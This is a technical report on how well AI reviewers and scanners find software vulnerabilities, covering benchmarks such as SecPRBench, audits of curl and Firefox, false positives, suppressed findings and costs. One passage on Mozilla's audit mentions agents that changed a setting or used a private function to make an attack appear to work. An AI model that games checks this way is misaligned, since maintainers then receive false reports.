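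Agents could raise or lower the number of commits that contribute to a vulnerability. An agent that writes a whole feature in one pull request may put all the parts of a flaw into a single diff. But Sun and colleagues found that agents copy vulnerable patterns from existing code. If they do this repeatedly, one fix may have to correct copies from many commits, as in Exponent CMS. That would raise the number even if each copy was dangerous by itself and a reviewer could have caught it in its own diff.

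Planted flaws may be harder to find in a long series of changes. In a paired test on 143 cases in *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), one AI reviewer caught 80% of the flaws when it saw the full run of commits and 90% when it saw only the relevant ones.

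## How many vulnerabilities AI reviewers find

A reviewer who sees one change at a time can report a complete flaw only when reviewing the activating change. SecPRBench, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, measures how often AI reviewers report the flaw at that point. The evidence on full-repository analysis is less uniform, because it comes from benchmarks with different scoring rules and from audits of real projects, whose maintainers decided which reports were right.

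### How SecPRBench works

SecPRBench contains 265 changes that each introduced a vulnerability into one of nine widely used projects, including the browser Firefox, the database SQLite, and curl, a program that transfers data over networks. The projects merged all the changes before anyone reported the flaws, so any review at the time missed them.

An AI agent reviews a change with the repository as context. It receives the diff, the commit message and a copy of the repository as it stood after the change. It can open any file but has no web access, project history or description of the flaw.

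An AI agent traced each fix back to the change that introduced the flaw. Because such tracing is unreliable, the researchers checked most of the results by running the same attack on three versions of the program:

| Version | Required result |
|---|---|
| Just before the change | The attack fails |
| Just after the change | The attack works |
| After the change, with the later fix added | The attack fails |

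Automatic checks, mostly of this kind, confirmed 217 cases. People judged the other 48, some of which involved timing-dependent flaws that are hard to trigger reliably. In seven of those 48, the change was a failed attempt to fix an existing flaw.

Each case also includes a second version of the change with the later repair applied. Agents review both versions and should not report the original flaw in the repaired one.

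An agent gets credit only if it explains what causes the flaw. In one case, a change to Wasmtime, which runs programs in the WebAssembly format, made a function expect table numbers from one numbering system. An unchanged caller still supplied numbers from another, so the program could access the wrong table. A report that explained this mismatch counted as a find, but one that flagged the same line with a general warning about limits did not.

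Claude Opus 5.5 judged the reports, although it was also one of the models under test. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged them instead, the two judges agreed on 96.9% of the reports that contained any findings. The switch changed Opus's own result on only seven flaws, some for the better and some for the worse.

### What the models found

| Model | Flaws found, of 265 | Recall | Recall for memory errors | Recall for logic errors |
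|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | 84.0% | 69.8% |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | 82.4% | 67.4% |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | 85.6% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | 85.6% | 61.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | 68.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | 69.6% | 43.0% |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 44.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | 40.0% | 18.6% |

Between them, the eight models found 242 of the 265 flaws (91.3%). The differences among the top four are small enough to be due to chance, especially since each model reviewed each change only once. The gap between generations is clearer. GPT-6 sol found all but four of the flaws that the older GPT-5.6 sol found, plus 58 others.

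These figures apply to systems software written in C, C++ or Rust, and are weak evidence about web applications. They also cover only flaws that somebody later discovered, and undiscovered flaws may be harder for AI reviewers to find too.

The benchmark does not measure precision, because an agent's other reports might describe real flaws that the researchers had not recorded. The companions don't measure it either. The judge never credited an agent with finding the original flaw in a companion, but it was instructed to credit only flaws still present in the code, so it would have rejected a mistaken report of the repaired flaw.

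### Right file, wrong explanation

In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. For example, a nine-line change to curl left a request pointing to memory that the program would free when it closed the connection. All eight models reported something in that file, but four described a memory leak and the three GPT models described a logic error.

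A developer who investigated such a report might still find the real flaw, or might fix the wrong problem and consider the matter closed. The diff also made the right file easier for the agents to find, because it almost always included that file. An agent that searches a whole repository has to find the file first.

Recall fell as the cause of a flaw spread across more files. It was 69.6% when one file was enough to understand the cause and 38.5% when it took five or more. Large changes were harder to review, but this does not explain the whole drop, because recall still fell from 59.0% to 38.6% among changes to six or more files.

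This qualifies the earlier argument that a reviewer with repository access can catch a multi-commit flaw at the change that activates it. The reviewer can read all the parts of the flaw but often does not connect them. However, the researchers counted files rather than commits, so their figures do not directly measure what share of multi-commit flaws reviewers catch.

### Two security harnesses

A harness is the program that gives a model its tools and instructions and keeps it working through a task. Yang and colleagues compared two security harnesses with direct review, in which the same model worked in a general coding harness.

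| Comparison | Changes reviewed | Recall with direct review | Recall with security harness | Reports per change, direct → security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol in OpenAI's Codex Security | 265 | 55.8% | 47.5% | 1.7 → 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Defending Code | 260 | 73.8% | 81.5% | 2.5 → 8.4 |

Codex Security missed flaws mostly by reporting nothing at all, as it did for 21 of the 31 flaws that only direct review found. It found nine flaws that direct review missed. The researchers ran it as a scan of the diff, without its option to delegate work to several agents, so other settings might give different results.

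Defending Code found more flaws, but it cost more and produced over three times as many reports. It completed reviews for 22 of the 23 flaws that no model had found in direct review, and it found six of them. Each of those six reviews contained 14 to 32 findings, so a developer would have had a lot to read before reaching the right one.

The harnesses may therefore differ partly in how readily they report a possible vulnerability. Every change in the main test contained a vulnerability, which favours a reviewer that reports freely. Most ordinary changes contain none, so a more cautious reviewer could be better for them.

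### Benchmarks that start from the whole repository

*VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 184 security advisories covering 23 popular repositories. An agent receives the vulnerable repository and the advisory's title and description. It has to identify where an attacker's input enters the program, where it does harm, and the path between them. In the discussion-site example, it would need to name the line in `save_name` that reads the form and the call to `page.write`. The scoring allows each location to be off by up to five lines.

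Of the 31 advisories with the longest paths, the best combination of model and harness found 7 (22.6%). The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found only 3 in a different harness. Ji and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download, so the results do not show how well the leading closed models would do.

In about 27% of the failures, the agent did not name the right file for either end of the path. This failure is rare in SecPRBench, where the diff points to the right place. But an agent that had read the advisory was not doing a blind audit, and Ji and colleagues' strict line-number rules could exclude a finding that would have helped a developer.

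VLoc Bench is closer to a blind search, because agents are told only the general type of flaw, such as cross-site scripting. In *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 500 known vulnerabilities from 290 repositories. The agents had to name the files that the eventual fix changed.

GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best combined score for recall and precision. On average, it named 22% of the correct files, and 31% of the files it named were correct. For 38.4% of the vulnerabilities, none of the 27 models named a correct file. Static analysers had lower average recall than GPT-5.5, at 15.5% for Semgrep and 3% for CodeQL.

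Each agent could run only 15 commands, far fewer than a serious audit would need. The scoring also counts a file as a wrong answer if the fix did not change it, even if the file contains another real flaw of the same type.

Microsoft reports much higher recall for MDASH, a system in which specialised agents scan code, debate each other's findings and try to exploit them. According to InfoQ (2026), MDASH found 96% of past vulnerabilities in the Windows component `clfs.sys` and 100% in `tcpip.sys`. These are Microsoft's own figures for single components, and some of the flaws may have been in the models' training data.

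| Test | What the reviewer receives | What counts as a find | Best recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecPRBench | The change that introduced the flaw, and the repository | An explanation of the cause | 78.1%, or 81.5% on 260 cases with a security harness |
| VulnGym, hardest cases | The repository and a description of the flaw | Both ends of the path, within five lines | 22.6% |
| VLoc Bench | The repository and the type of flaw | Files that the fix changed | 22% of the files |
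| Microsoft's MDASH tests | One Windows component | Vulnerabilities already on record | 96% and 100% |

These tests have different targets, so their results cannot show whether change review or full-repository analysis finds more vulnerabilities. An agent in SecPRBench starts with a diff of at most 30 files that contains or exposes a flaw, while an agent in VLoc Bench starts with the entire repository and a short list of permitted commands. Even if the two agents were equally skilled, the one with the diff would probably score higher.

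### What audits of real projects have found

Nobody knows in advance what flaws current code contains, so audits of it avoid the problem of known answers but cannot measure recall, the share of existing flaws that a reviewer finds.

One such audit covered Firefox, which has millions of lines of code. Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to identify 271 security bugs, which it fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla ran many agents in parallel, each with a target file. An agent could report a memory error only after triggering it. Mozilla's engineers saw fewer than 15 false reports of the most common kind, in which the agent had changed a setting or used a private function to make an attack work.

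Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) lists one bug that had been in the browser for 20 years and another for 15. Triggering the 15-year-old bug required a precise combination of events in distant parts of the browser, so the system could find flaws that involved other files even though it started from a single file.

The records for curl are more detailed, because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes his team's verdicts. The maintainer of radare2, a toolkit for examining compiled programs, has also described a large audit:

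| Audit | Lines of code | Reports | Real flaws | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| curl, Anthropic's Mythos, May 2026 | 178,000 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| curl, AISLE, August 2026 | About 176,000 | 29 | 28 | 24 |
| curl, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | About 176,000 | 45 | 41 | 5 |
| radare2, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, autumn 2026 | Over 1 million | 372 | 372 | 372, by the maintainer's standard |

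The May figures come from *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026). That audit also described about twenty bugs without classing them as vulnerabilities. The August figures combine curl's public decisions with those in a press release from AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI security scans.

Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counted 36 of the 45 reports from the November audit as "just a bug". Three did not describe bugs, and one had the facts backwards and proposed a patch that would have created the vulnerability it described. By then, curl had raised its standard for calling a minor flaw a vulnerability, which makes the November vulnerability count look lower compared with earlier counts.

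The radare2 maintainer was less critical. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) tested every report and found no false positives. The two OSS Scanner audits found fairly similar numbers of real flaws per thousand lines, 0.23 in curl and at most 0.37 in radare2. The curl figure falls to 0.03 if only vulnerabilities are counted. Much of the apparent difference between the projects may therefore come from how each maintainer defines a vulnerability.

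The number of unchecked reports is an even poorer measure of how many vulnerabilities AI reviewers find. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

Stenberg wrote in March 2026 that vulnerabilities in curl were eight years old on average when they were reported. The oldest known one, which AISLE discovered, first appeared in a release on March 22, 2001. Earlier reviewers and tools missed these flaws, but a modern reviewer checking each change might have caught them. In SecPRBench, how long a flaw went unfixed had no clear effect on whether the models found it.

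### Do repeated scans help?

curl's experience suggests that a project should not stop after one scan, or rely on one scanner. By May 2026, earlier AI scans had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes. In June, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, a security engineer spent a week on the code, presumably with OpenAI's models. The engineer listed 22 issues, and curl treated one as a confirmed vulnerability.

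On August 24, Stenberg reported that Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security's list was empty. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports that his company, AISLE, then scanned the code and sent 29 reports. Within days, curl's security team had accepted six as vulnerabilities. An empty list therefore showed only that those tools had stopped finding flaws. Fort has a product to sell, but curl's maintainers decided which reports were valid.

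A better model can also find more vulnerabilities. Jacobs reports in *Mozilla uses Anthropic's Mythos to uncover 271 bugs in Firefox 150* that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Mozilla also improved its harness in the meantime, so the model does not account for the whole increase.

A simple formula predicts the benefit of repeated scans if each scan is independent. Suppose each scan has recall *q*. One scan misses a share 1 − *q* of the flaws, a second misses the same share of what remains, and so on. After *k* scans:

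```
share missed = (1 − q)^k
share found  = 1 − (1 − q)^k
```

With *q* = 0.5 and *k* = 3, the scans miss 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of the flaws and find 87.5%.

The formula overstates the gain when some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose each scan has a 90% chance of finding any given flaw in one half of the set and a 10% chance in the other half. Average recall is still 50%, but the first scan finds most of the easy flaws, leaving mainly hard ones for later scans.

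| Number of scans | Every flaw has a 50% chance | Half have a 90% chance, half have 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 63.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 82.6% |

SecPRBench shows a similar pattern across different models. If the misses of Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 were independent, all three would miss 0.219 × 0.238 × 0.253 = 1.3% of the 265 flaws, or three or four. In fact, all three missed the same 27 flaws. For all eight models, the same calculation predicts 0.05 shared misses, but there were 23.

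Yang and colleagues could not tell why the models missed so many of the same vulnerabilities. Those vulnerabilities may be unusually hard to find, the scoring criteria may be too strict, the judge may have repeated the same mistakes, or the models may have learned from similar data. Repeated runs of one model would probably have even more misses in common than runs of different models, but the researchers did not test this.

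A project can repeat change-by-change review as well as full-repository analysis, for example by reviewing each change three times or with three models. But a later full analysis can use a model that did not exist when the project merged the change.

### The same flaw in neighbouring versions

A later scan also examines a slightly different program. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (October 2026), Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues investigated whether this affects the result. They took known vulnerabilities that an AI agent had found in one version of a program, then ran the agent on earlier and later commits, asking it to produce an input that triggered the flaw. They replayed the attack on each version to check that the flaw was still there.

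The agent often succeeded on one commit and failed on the next. In the networking library Mongoose, a developer moved some code for copying and sending data into a helper function, `tx_payload`. The edit did not change the program's behaviour, but it left two relevant function calls in separate files. The agent found the flaw in the version before this edit, but in the version after it, the agent followed a false lead until its budget ran out.

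An agent can give different results on identical code, so one success followed by one failure does not prove that the edit mattered. For stronger evidence, the researchers ran a larger experiment in the same study, applying 21 kinds of ordinary edit to vulnerable programs and checking that the tests still passed and the flaw remained. GPT-5.6 sol's average success rate fell from 63.3% on the original versions to 36.8% on the edited ones.

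The researchers had selected programs on which that model had already succeeded, which favours the original versions. But the average across six combinations of model and harness also fell, from 32.8% to 20.4%. Quadrupling GPT-5.6 sol's budget did not close its gap.

The result of a change review can therefore depend on how the author happened to arrange the code. A full analysis of each later version gives the reviewer another arrangement to examine. The flaws it misses might then vary more from scan to scan than if it scanned one version repeatedly, although an edit can also make a flaw harder to find. Zhu and colleagues measured average success, not the share of flaws that at least one attempt found, so their results do not show how many more flaws scanning later versions would find.

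### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published test of both methods with the same AI model on the same project history. Majumdar scanned code both commit by commit and as a whole, but he used two static analysers and only 15 vulnerabilities. A fairer comparison could work as follows:

1. Choose a period in a project's history and identify the vulnerabilities that became active during it, using attacks to confirm the activating changes. Keep the harmless changes in the history as well.
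2. Have a model review every change as it arrives, with access to the repository at that point.
3. Give the same model the same total budget for full analyses at regular intervals. If 1,000 reviews use 20,000 tokens (units of text) each, the same 20 million tokens would pay for ten full analyses of 2 million each.
4. Judge both sets of reports by the same standard. Record false reports and how long each flaw stayed on the main branch before the model reported it.
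5. Repeat the whole experiment several times, because a model's results vary between runs.

The researchers would need to count flaws that predate the chosen period separately, since change review may not report them. They could also test splitting the budget between the two methods.

curl and Firefox would be good candidates, because SecPRBench already includes confirmed activating changes for both. It has only 26 cases from curl and 27 from Firefox, however, so a single flaw would change recall by almost four percentage points. A reliable comparison would need several projects. It would also need flaws that became public after the model's training ended, or the model might remember them instead of finding them.

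## False positives, repeated reports and suppressed findings

A reviewer can raise its recall by reporting everything it suspects, but somebody then has to check all those reports. Most tools therefore filter their findings before showing them, which can remove true reports along with false ones.

### Four kinds of unwanted report

Developers often call any unwelcome report a false positive. It helps to separate four problems, because they have different remedies:

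| Kind of report | Example | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible flaw | SQL injection in a function that never runs a query | Both methods |
| Real but unimportant | A crash that only an administrator can cause | Both methods |
| Already known | A flaw the team decided last year to accept | Full-repository analysis |
| Duplicate | Two reports of the same missing check | Full-repository analysis, especially by several people or tools |

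In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), Claude models reported an impossible SQL injection in all 25 scans of a small test program. The program inserted a visitor's text into a database command, but then passed the command to a function called `dbQuery`, which only printed it and returned an empty list. Static analysers make similar mistakes. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), CodeQL produced 6,345 warnings about values that might be missing in the multimedia software gpac. About 4,800 concerned functions that, by the project's own conventions, always return a value. A change reviewer that made the same mistake would raise these warnings a few at a time, while a full analysis raises them all at once.

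In change review, developers seem to reject more comments because the code is deliberate than because the comment is wrong. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) covers 470 discussions of unresolved AI review comments. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment without closing the thread. Of the other 356, developers defended the code as deliberate in 112 (31%), called the comment wrong in 67 (19%) and pointed to an existing fix in 12 (3%). These discussions may not be typical, because developers replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments.

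Every full analysis reports each old flaw again until someone fixes or dismisses it. Full scans of several branches also report the same flaw once per branch. Semgrep therefore recommends full scans only for the main branch and, for other branches, scans that report only new findings.

People who scan the same project separately also submit duplicate reports. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*, the Linux kernel's private security list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Most described real bugs, but the senders used similar tools and could not see each other's reports. TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug hunters have ruined Linux security mailing list* quotes Torvalds complaining that maintainers spend their time forwarding reports or replying that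 the bug was fixed weeks ago.

### A worked example of precision

Precision depends on how common flaws are as well as on how good the reviewer is. Suppose 2% of a project's 1,000 changes contain a vulnerability. The reviewer has a recall of 74%, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in SecPRBench, and makes one false report on 5% of the clean changes. The 2% and 5% are assumptions, since SecPRBench did not measure precision.

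```
true reports  = 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.74 = 14.8
false reports = 1,000 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 49
precision     = 14.8 ÷ (14.8 + 49)  = 23%
```

Suppose a full analysis covers 10,000 functions, 40 of which contain a latent flaw, and the analysis has 50% recall and produces 100 false reports.

```
true reports  = 40 × 0.50         = 20
false reports                     = 100
precision     = 20 ÷ (20 + 100)   = 17%
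```

The full analysis falsely flags only about 1% of sound functions, while the change-by-change review falsely flags 5% of clean changes. The full analysis still has lower precision, because only 0.4% of functions have a flaw. It could easily have had the higher precision, which would be 25% if it had made 60 false reports instead of 100.

If a tool remembers which reports developers have marked as false, it can avoid repeating them in a second full analysis. Suppose an AI reviewer's first run finds 20 flaws and makes 100 false reports. Developers fix the flaws, mark the false reports as false, and run the same reviewer again without changing any other code. It finds 10 of the 20 remaining flaws and makes another 100 false reports, 75 of which repeat earlier ones.

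| Run | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| Second, without memory | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Second, with memory | 10 | 25 | 29% |

A static analyser with unchanged rules would repeat all 100 false reports and find nothing new, so with memory its second report would be empty. Memory helps change review less, because the next 1,000 changes contain mostly new code. It mainly prevents repeated comments each time the author updates the same pull request.

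These gains depend on whether the developers judged the first reports correctly. If they marked a real flaw as a false positive, the tool would hide it in every later run.

### Measured precision

Studies of ordinary pull requests usually measure how developers respond to comments, not whether the comments are correct. Cynthia and colleagues examined 54,713 comments by AI reviewers in 341 Python projects. Developers resolved 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. But a comment counts as resolved once someone marks it as resolved, even if the code stays the same. Many of Copilot's comments also concerned documentation or style. At Facebook, Infer's fix rate rose sharply while its false-positive rate stayed the same, which is a reason not to treat such figures as a measure of precision.

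*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis in which developers addressed 0.9% to 19.2% of AI reviewers' comments, depending on the tool. Chowdhury and colleagues examined 98 pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed and that were closed without merging. They counted a comment as useful if it contained keywords about topics such as crashes, security or performance. In 59 of the 98 pull requests (60.2%), at most 30% of the comments counted as useful. The average share of useful comments was below 60% for 12 of the 13 review tools. However, an incorrect comment can still contain one of the keywords, and unmerged pull requests may attract worse comments than others.

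Measurements on whole repositories come closer to precision. Li and colleagues tested several tools on 24 active projects or parts of projects, looking for one type of flaw in each. They included two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code:

| Tool | Precision, C/C++ | Precision, Java | Average reports per project, C/C++ and Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 91% | 68% | 2.4 and 1.5 |
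| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 18% | 6.0 and 5.1 |
| CodeQL | 14% | 23% | 753 and 6.7 |

Codex's figures are based on only about 22 reports for each group of languages. Codex also labelled the reports, including its own, as true or false. People checked 621 of the labels and agreed with 94%. In a separate test on 155 known Java vulnerabilities, Codex, the more precise agent, found 64%, while Claude Code found 82%.

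In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) measured higher precision for most models. They ran 24 combinations of model and harness on one production codebase and reviewed the security findings. Precision ranged from 65.5% to 94.5%, but only after each model had rechecked its own reports and discarded those it judged false.

These figures count a report of a minor flaw as correct. Maintainers' feedback suggested that the models usually overstated severity, partly because they could not see all the other protections around the code. In the November audit of curl, precision was 91% if any real bug counts (41 of 45 reports), but 11% if only vulnerabilities count (5 of 45).

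### OpenAI's figures for Codex Security

OpenAI reports that in 30 days of beta testing, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits in outside repositories and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, together roughly one for every 100 commits. OpenAI also reports that during the beta, the false-positive rate fell by more than 50% and the rate of findings with overstated severity fell by more than 90%.

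OpenAI gave neither the starting nor the final false-positive rate, so a halving could mean a fall from 80% to 40% or from 10% to 5%. It also did not report how many of the 11,353 findings people had confirmed, how many less severe findings there were, or how many vulnerabilities the product missed. Readers therefore cannot calculate precision or recall.

The product reported critical findings in under 0.1% of commits. OpenAI presents this low rate as evidence that the product finds serious problems without much noise, but a reviewer that missed most critical flaws would also have a low rate.

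### Matching new findings with old ones

A tool has to match a dismissed finding to the same finding in later scans to keep it suppressed. Semgrep's fingerprint, described earlier, still matches after an edit moves the code within its file. But the fingerprint includes the file's path, so renaming the file can make an old finding look new.

Findings from AI reviewers are harder to match because the model may describe the same flaw differently each time. *Agentic Security* (2026) recommends setting severity from a fixed table instead of asking the model, and removing duplicates with a hash, a short code computed from a finding's content. The hash must leave out the model's prose, or a change of wording will produce a new hash. Galea Curmi and Wilde instead used a model to help decide whether two reports had the same cause.

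Matching new findings to old ones too loosely can hide real flaws. Evron (2026), in *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet*, found a case in deepsec, an open-source scanner from Vercel that compared findings by vulnerability type and title. If a developer had marked a flaw as fixed and a later change brought it back, deepsec merged the correct new finding into the old record and kept the "fixed" status. The finding then appeared in neither the pull-request comment nor the exported results, and the scan finished as a success. The same happened if the old status was "false positive".

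An exact match can also hide a flaw. Suppose a tool does not recognise the earlier function `quote` as a sanitiser, so it reports an injection flaw in `find_user`, and a developer correctly dismisses the report. Later, a pull request weakens `quote`, which makes the flaw real. The path, the rule and the matching line in `find_user` have not changed, so a fingerprint made from them still matches the dismissed finding, and the tool hides the report. To prevent this, the tool could record which code the dismissal relied on and reopen the finding when that code changes.

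### Limits that leave code or findings out

Across 12 open-source security harnesses, Evron identified 13 ways that vulnerabilities can be lost, including the deepsec case. Evron calls a loss silent if neither the tool's report nor its other documented outputs name the missing item or count it as skipped. Many of the losses came from steps that developers had added to reduce costs or false positives. Evron did not measure how often the losses occur in real repositories, and developers fixed many of the problems before the study appeared.

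Some tools limit how much code they analyse. OpenAnt, which Evron's company maintains, had an optional limit under which it analysed only the highest-priority pieces of code and left out the rest without notice. Users could not tell from the report whether the remaining code had been found safe or had not been analysed.

Other tools limit how many findings they show. AWS, for example, shows at most 30 per differential scan. Unlike OpenAnt's cut-off, this limit is documented, so a customer who receives exactly 30 findings has reason to suspect there are more. The scan keeps the findings it rates most severe, so 30 overrated minor problems can push a serious flaw off the list.

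A scanner can also reuse old results instead of analysing the code again. The scanner raptor saved a model's verdicts indefinitely and could reuse them even after raptor itself was updated. If the update did not change the model or its instructions, unchanged code could keep an old "clean" verdict. A project that repeats a full analysis because its scanner has improved should therefore check that the scanner is not reusing old verdicts.

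### Checking a finding before reporting it

Many tools have a model check each finding a second time. Galea Curmi and Wilde examined 1,232 reports that models had rejected at this second check, and judged 680 of them (55%) to be true. Many of these were duplicates of findings the model had kept. After duplicates within each run were removed, the models had kept 3,979 confirmed findings and lost 455, so the second check removed about 10% of the confirmed findings. These totals combine all the models' runs, so they can include the same flaw many times.

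Reproducing a flaw gives stronger evidence that it is real. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes how GitHub began to require a working demonstration from outside researchers after receiving many reports with no real security impact. This rule moves the work of checking from the maintainer to the person who sends the report.

But a flaw can be real even if a tool fails to reproduce it. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) presents BugStone-E2E, a scanner that looks for patterns from past vulnerabilities and then tries to trigger what it finds. Its 2,933 findings in 14 projects fell into four groups:

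| Result | Findings |
|---|---|
| The scanner observed the problem while running the program | 644 |
| The scanner rejected the finding as not a bug or not exploitable | 1,099 |
| A path seemed possible, but running the program gave no evidence | 382 |
| The scanner had not yet tested the finding | 808 |

If BugStone-E2E showed only the 644 findings with evidence from a running program, it would hide 808 that it had never tested, 704 of them in the operating system FreeBSD. Other findings may need hardware or input that the test environment lacks. A report should therefore list "not exploitable" and "could not test" separately. Evidence from a running program also does not prove that an attacker can use a flaw, and only 62 of the 644 findings reached the scanner's highest level of confirmation.

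### Different results from the same code

AI reviewers can also report different findings when they scan the same code again. *The History Is the Detector* describes ten identical scans of Pillow, an image library for Python. In each scan, the same model judged the same 8,115 suspicious places in the code and reported between 125 and 147 findings. Together the scans reported 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in only one. Nearly all the variation came from the model judging the same code dangerous in one scan and safe in another.

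Such variation makes comparison with a baseline unreliable. On average, a second scan of the unchanged Pillow code reported 32 findings that the first had not. A tool that treats everything absent from the baseline as new would attribute those findings to the next change. About as many findings would disappear, and the tool might count them as fixed. A project can avoid attributing old flaws to a new change by checking whether each supposedly new flaw also exists in the earlier version.

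*Agentic Security* explains why two scans rarely proceed identically. If a model makes *L* choices during a scan, and each has at most probability *κ* of coming out the same way in two scans, the chance that every choice matches is at most *κ*^*L*. With *κ* = 0.99, this is 37% for 100 choices and less than 1% for 500. Tools can therefore make their results more stable by giving the model fewer choices, although two scans can still reach the same findings through different choices.

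*Antaeus* (2026) describes a system that analyses every function selected for review. On average, it found a confirmed vulnerability in more than 85% of repeated runs, compared with fewer than 60% for agents that chose where to look. The system also produced more false positives because it examined more code.

Recurrence across repeated scans can help a team decide which findings to check first, but it does not prove a finding right. Tal and colleagues counted findings separately for each of five combinations of model and settings, so one flaw can appear in their totals up to five times. Of 158 findings that matched a report from Snyk's own static analyser, 134 appeared in all five repeated scans. Of 161 findings without a match, 80 appeared only once. However, Snyk's analyser is not a complete record of the real flaws. It missed one injection flaw that appeared in every scan and that the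 researchers consider probably real. The impossible injection through `dbQuery` also appeared in every scan.

Varying results are a problem for companies that must prove to an auditor that they check their code. According to GitLab (2026), which sells both static and AI scanners, auditors rerun a scanner and confirm that the results match. An AI reviewer may fail this test, which a static analyser with fixed rules can normally pass. A company that uses an AI reviewer can save the version of the code, the model and its instructions, the full output and the decision on each finding. If the reviewer reproduced a flaw, the auditor can also rerun the attack on the code from before and after the fix.

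A repeatable scan can still be incomplete. If a scanner skips the same files each time without reporting it, an auditor who reruns the scan will get matching results. Evron recommends that scanners list every file, function and finding they skip, with the reason, which would let an auditor check what the scan covered.

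## What each method costs and how often to run a full analysis

Scanners often skip code to save money. A team that wants fuller coverage has to decide how much to spend and how to divide it between reviewing changes and re-analysing the whole repository.

### A cost model

Each method has a running cost and a checking cost, because somebody has to read the reports and decide which are right. For one month:

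```
change review = N × (c + r × h)
full analysis = F × (A + R × h)
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of changes reviewed |
| c | Price of reviewing one change |
| r | Average number of reports per change |
| F | Number of full analyses |
| A | Price of one full analysis |
| R | Number of reports to check after each full analysis |
| h | Cost of a person's time to check one report |

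The two methods cost the same when:

```
A = N × (c + r × h) ÷ F − R × h
```

If checking were free, this break-even price would be N × c ÷ F. With 1,000 changes a month at $0.44 each, it would be $440 per analysis with one full analysis a month, $110 with four, and $0.44 with one after every change.

The methods find different flaws, so spending the same amount on each may not bring equal value. A project that already reviews every change needs to know whether a full analysis would prevent more damage than it costs. Suppose the analysis finds *k* real flaws that change review missed, each of which would have cost the project *L* on average, and produces *R* reports that cost *h* each to handle. The project should then pay at most *k* × *L* − *R* × *h* for the analysis. For three flaws at $1,000 each and 50 reports at $25 each, that is $1,750.

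The $25 comes from a rough estimate of how long it takes to check a warning. Li and colleagues spent more than 150 person-hours examining 355 warnings, or about 25 minutes each. They also classified the causes of false reports, so a developer who knows the code and only has to check the warning may be faster. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, 25 minutes cost $25.

### Static analysers

Static analysers cost little to run, and GitLab puts the price of one scan at fractions of a cent. When Li and colleagues searched real projects for one type of flaw at a time, Semgrep averaged 38 seconds per project and CodeQL averaged 21 minutes, though CodeQL's slowest run took over six hours.

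At Facebook, waiting time was a bigger obstacle than price. In 2019, Infer took about 15 minutes on average to check a change, but could take more than an hour to analyse a whole app. Facebook considered an hour too slow for code review, because the discussion might end before Infer's comments arrived.

Zoncolan could analyse all 100 million lines of Facebook's web code in under 30 minutes, and Facebook ran it on every change. That could add up to a trillion lines a day, the equivalent of 10,000 passes over the codebase. If every pass took the full 30 minutes, about 208 would have been running at any moment. Unlike Facebook, most companies could not afford that many machines.

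CodeQL's overlay analysis makes a similar practice cheaper by reusing earlier work. GitHub describes the process for teams that run CodeQL on their own machines:

1. After each merge, CodeQL analyses the whole main branch and saves the resulting database, including intermediate results. The team also saves the identifier that Git computes from each file's contents.
2. When a pull request arrives, the team's software downloads the saved database and compares the identifiers to find files that the pull request added, changed or deleted.
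3. CodeQL processes only those files and combines them with the saved database to look for flaws.

GitHub says that incremental analysis, which includes overlay analysis and the filter for changed lines described earlier, can make scans up to ten times faster. Teams can use the two features separately. With overlay analysis but no filter, they should get alerts from the whole codebase on each pull request in much less time than a normal full scan takes.

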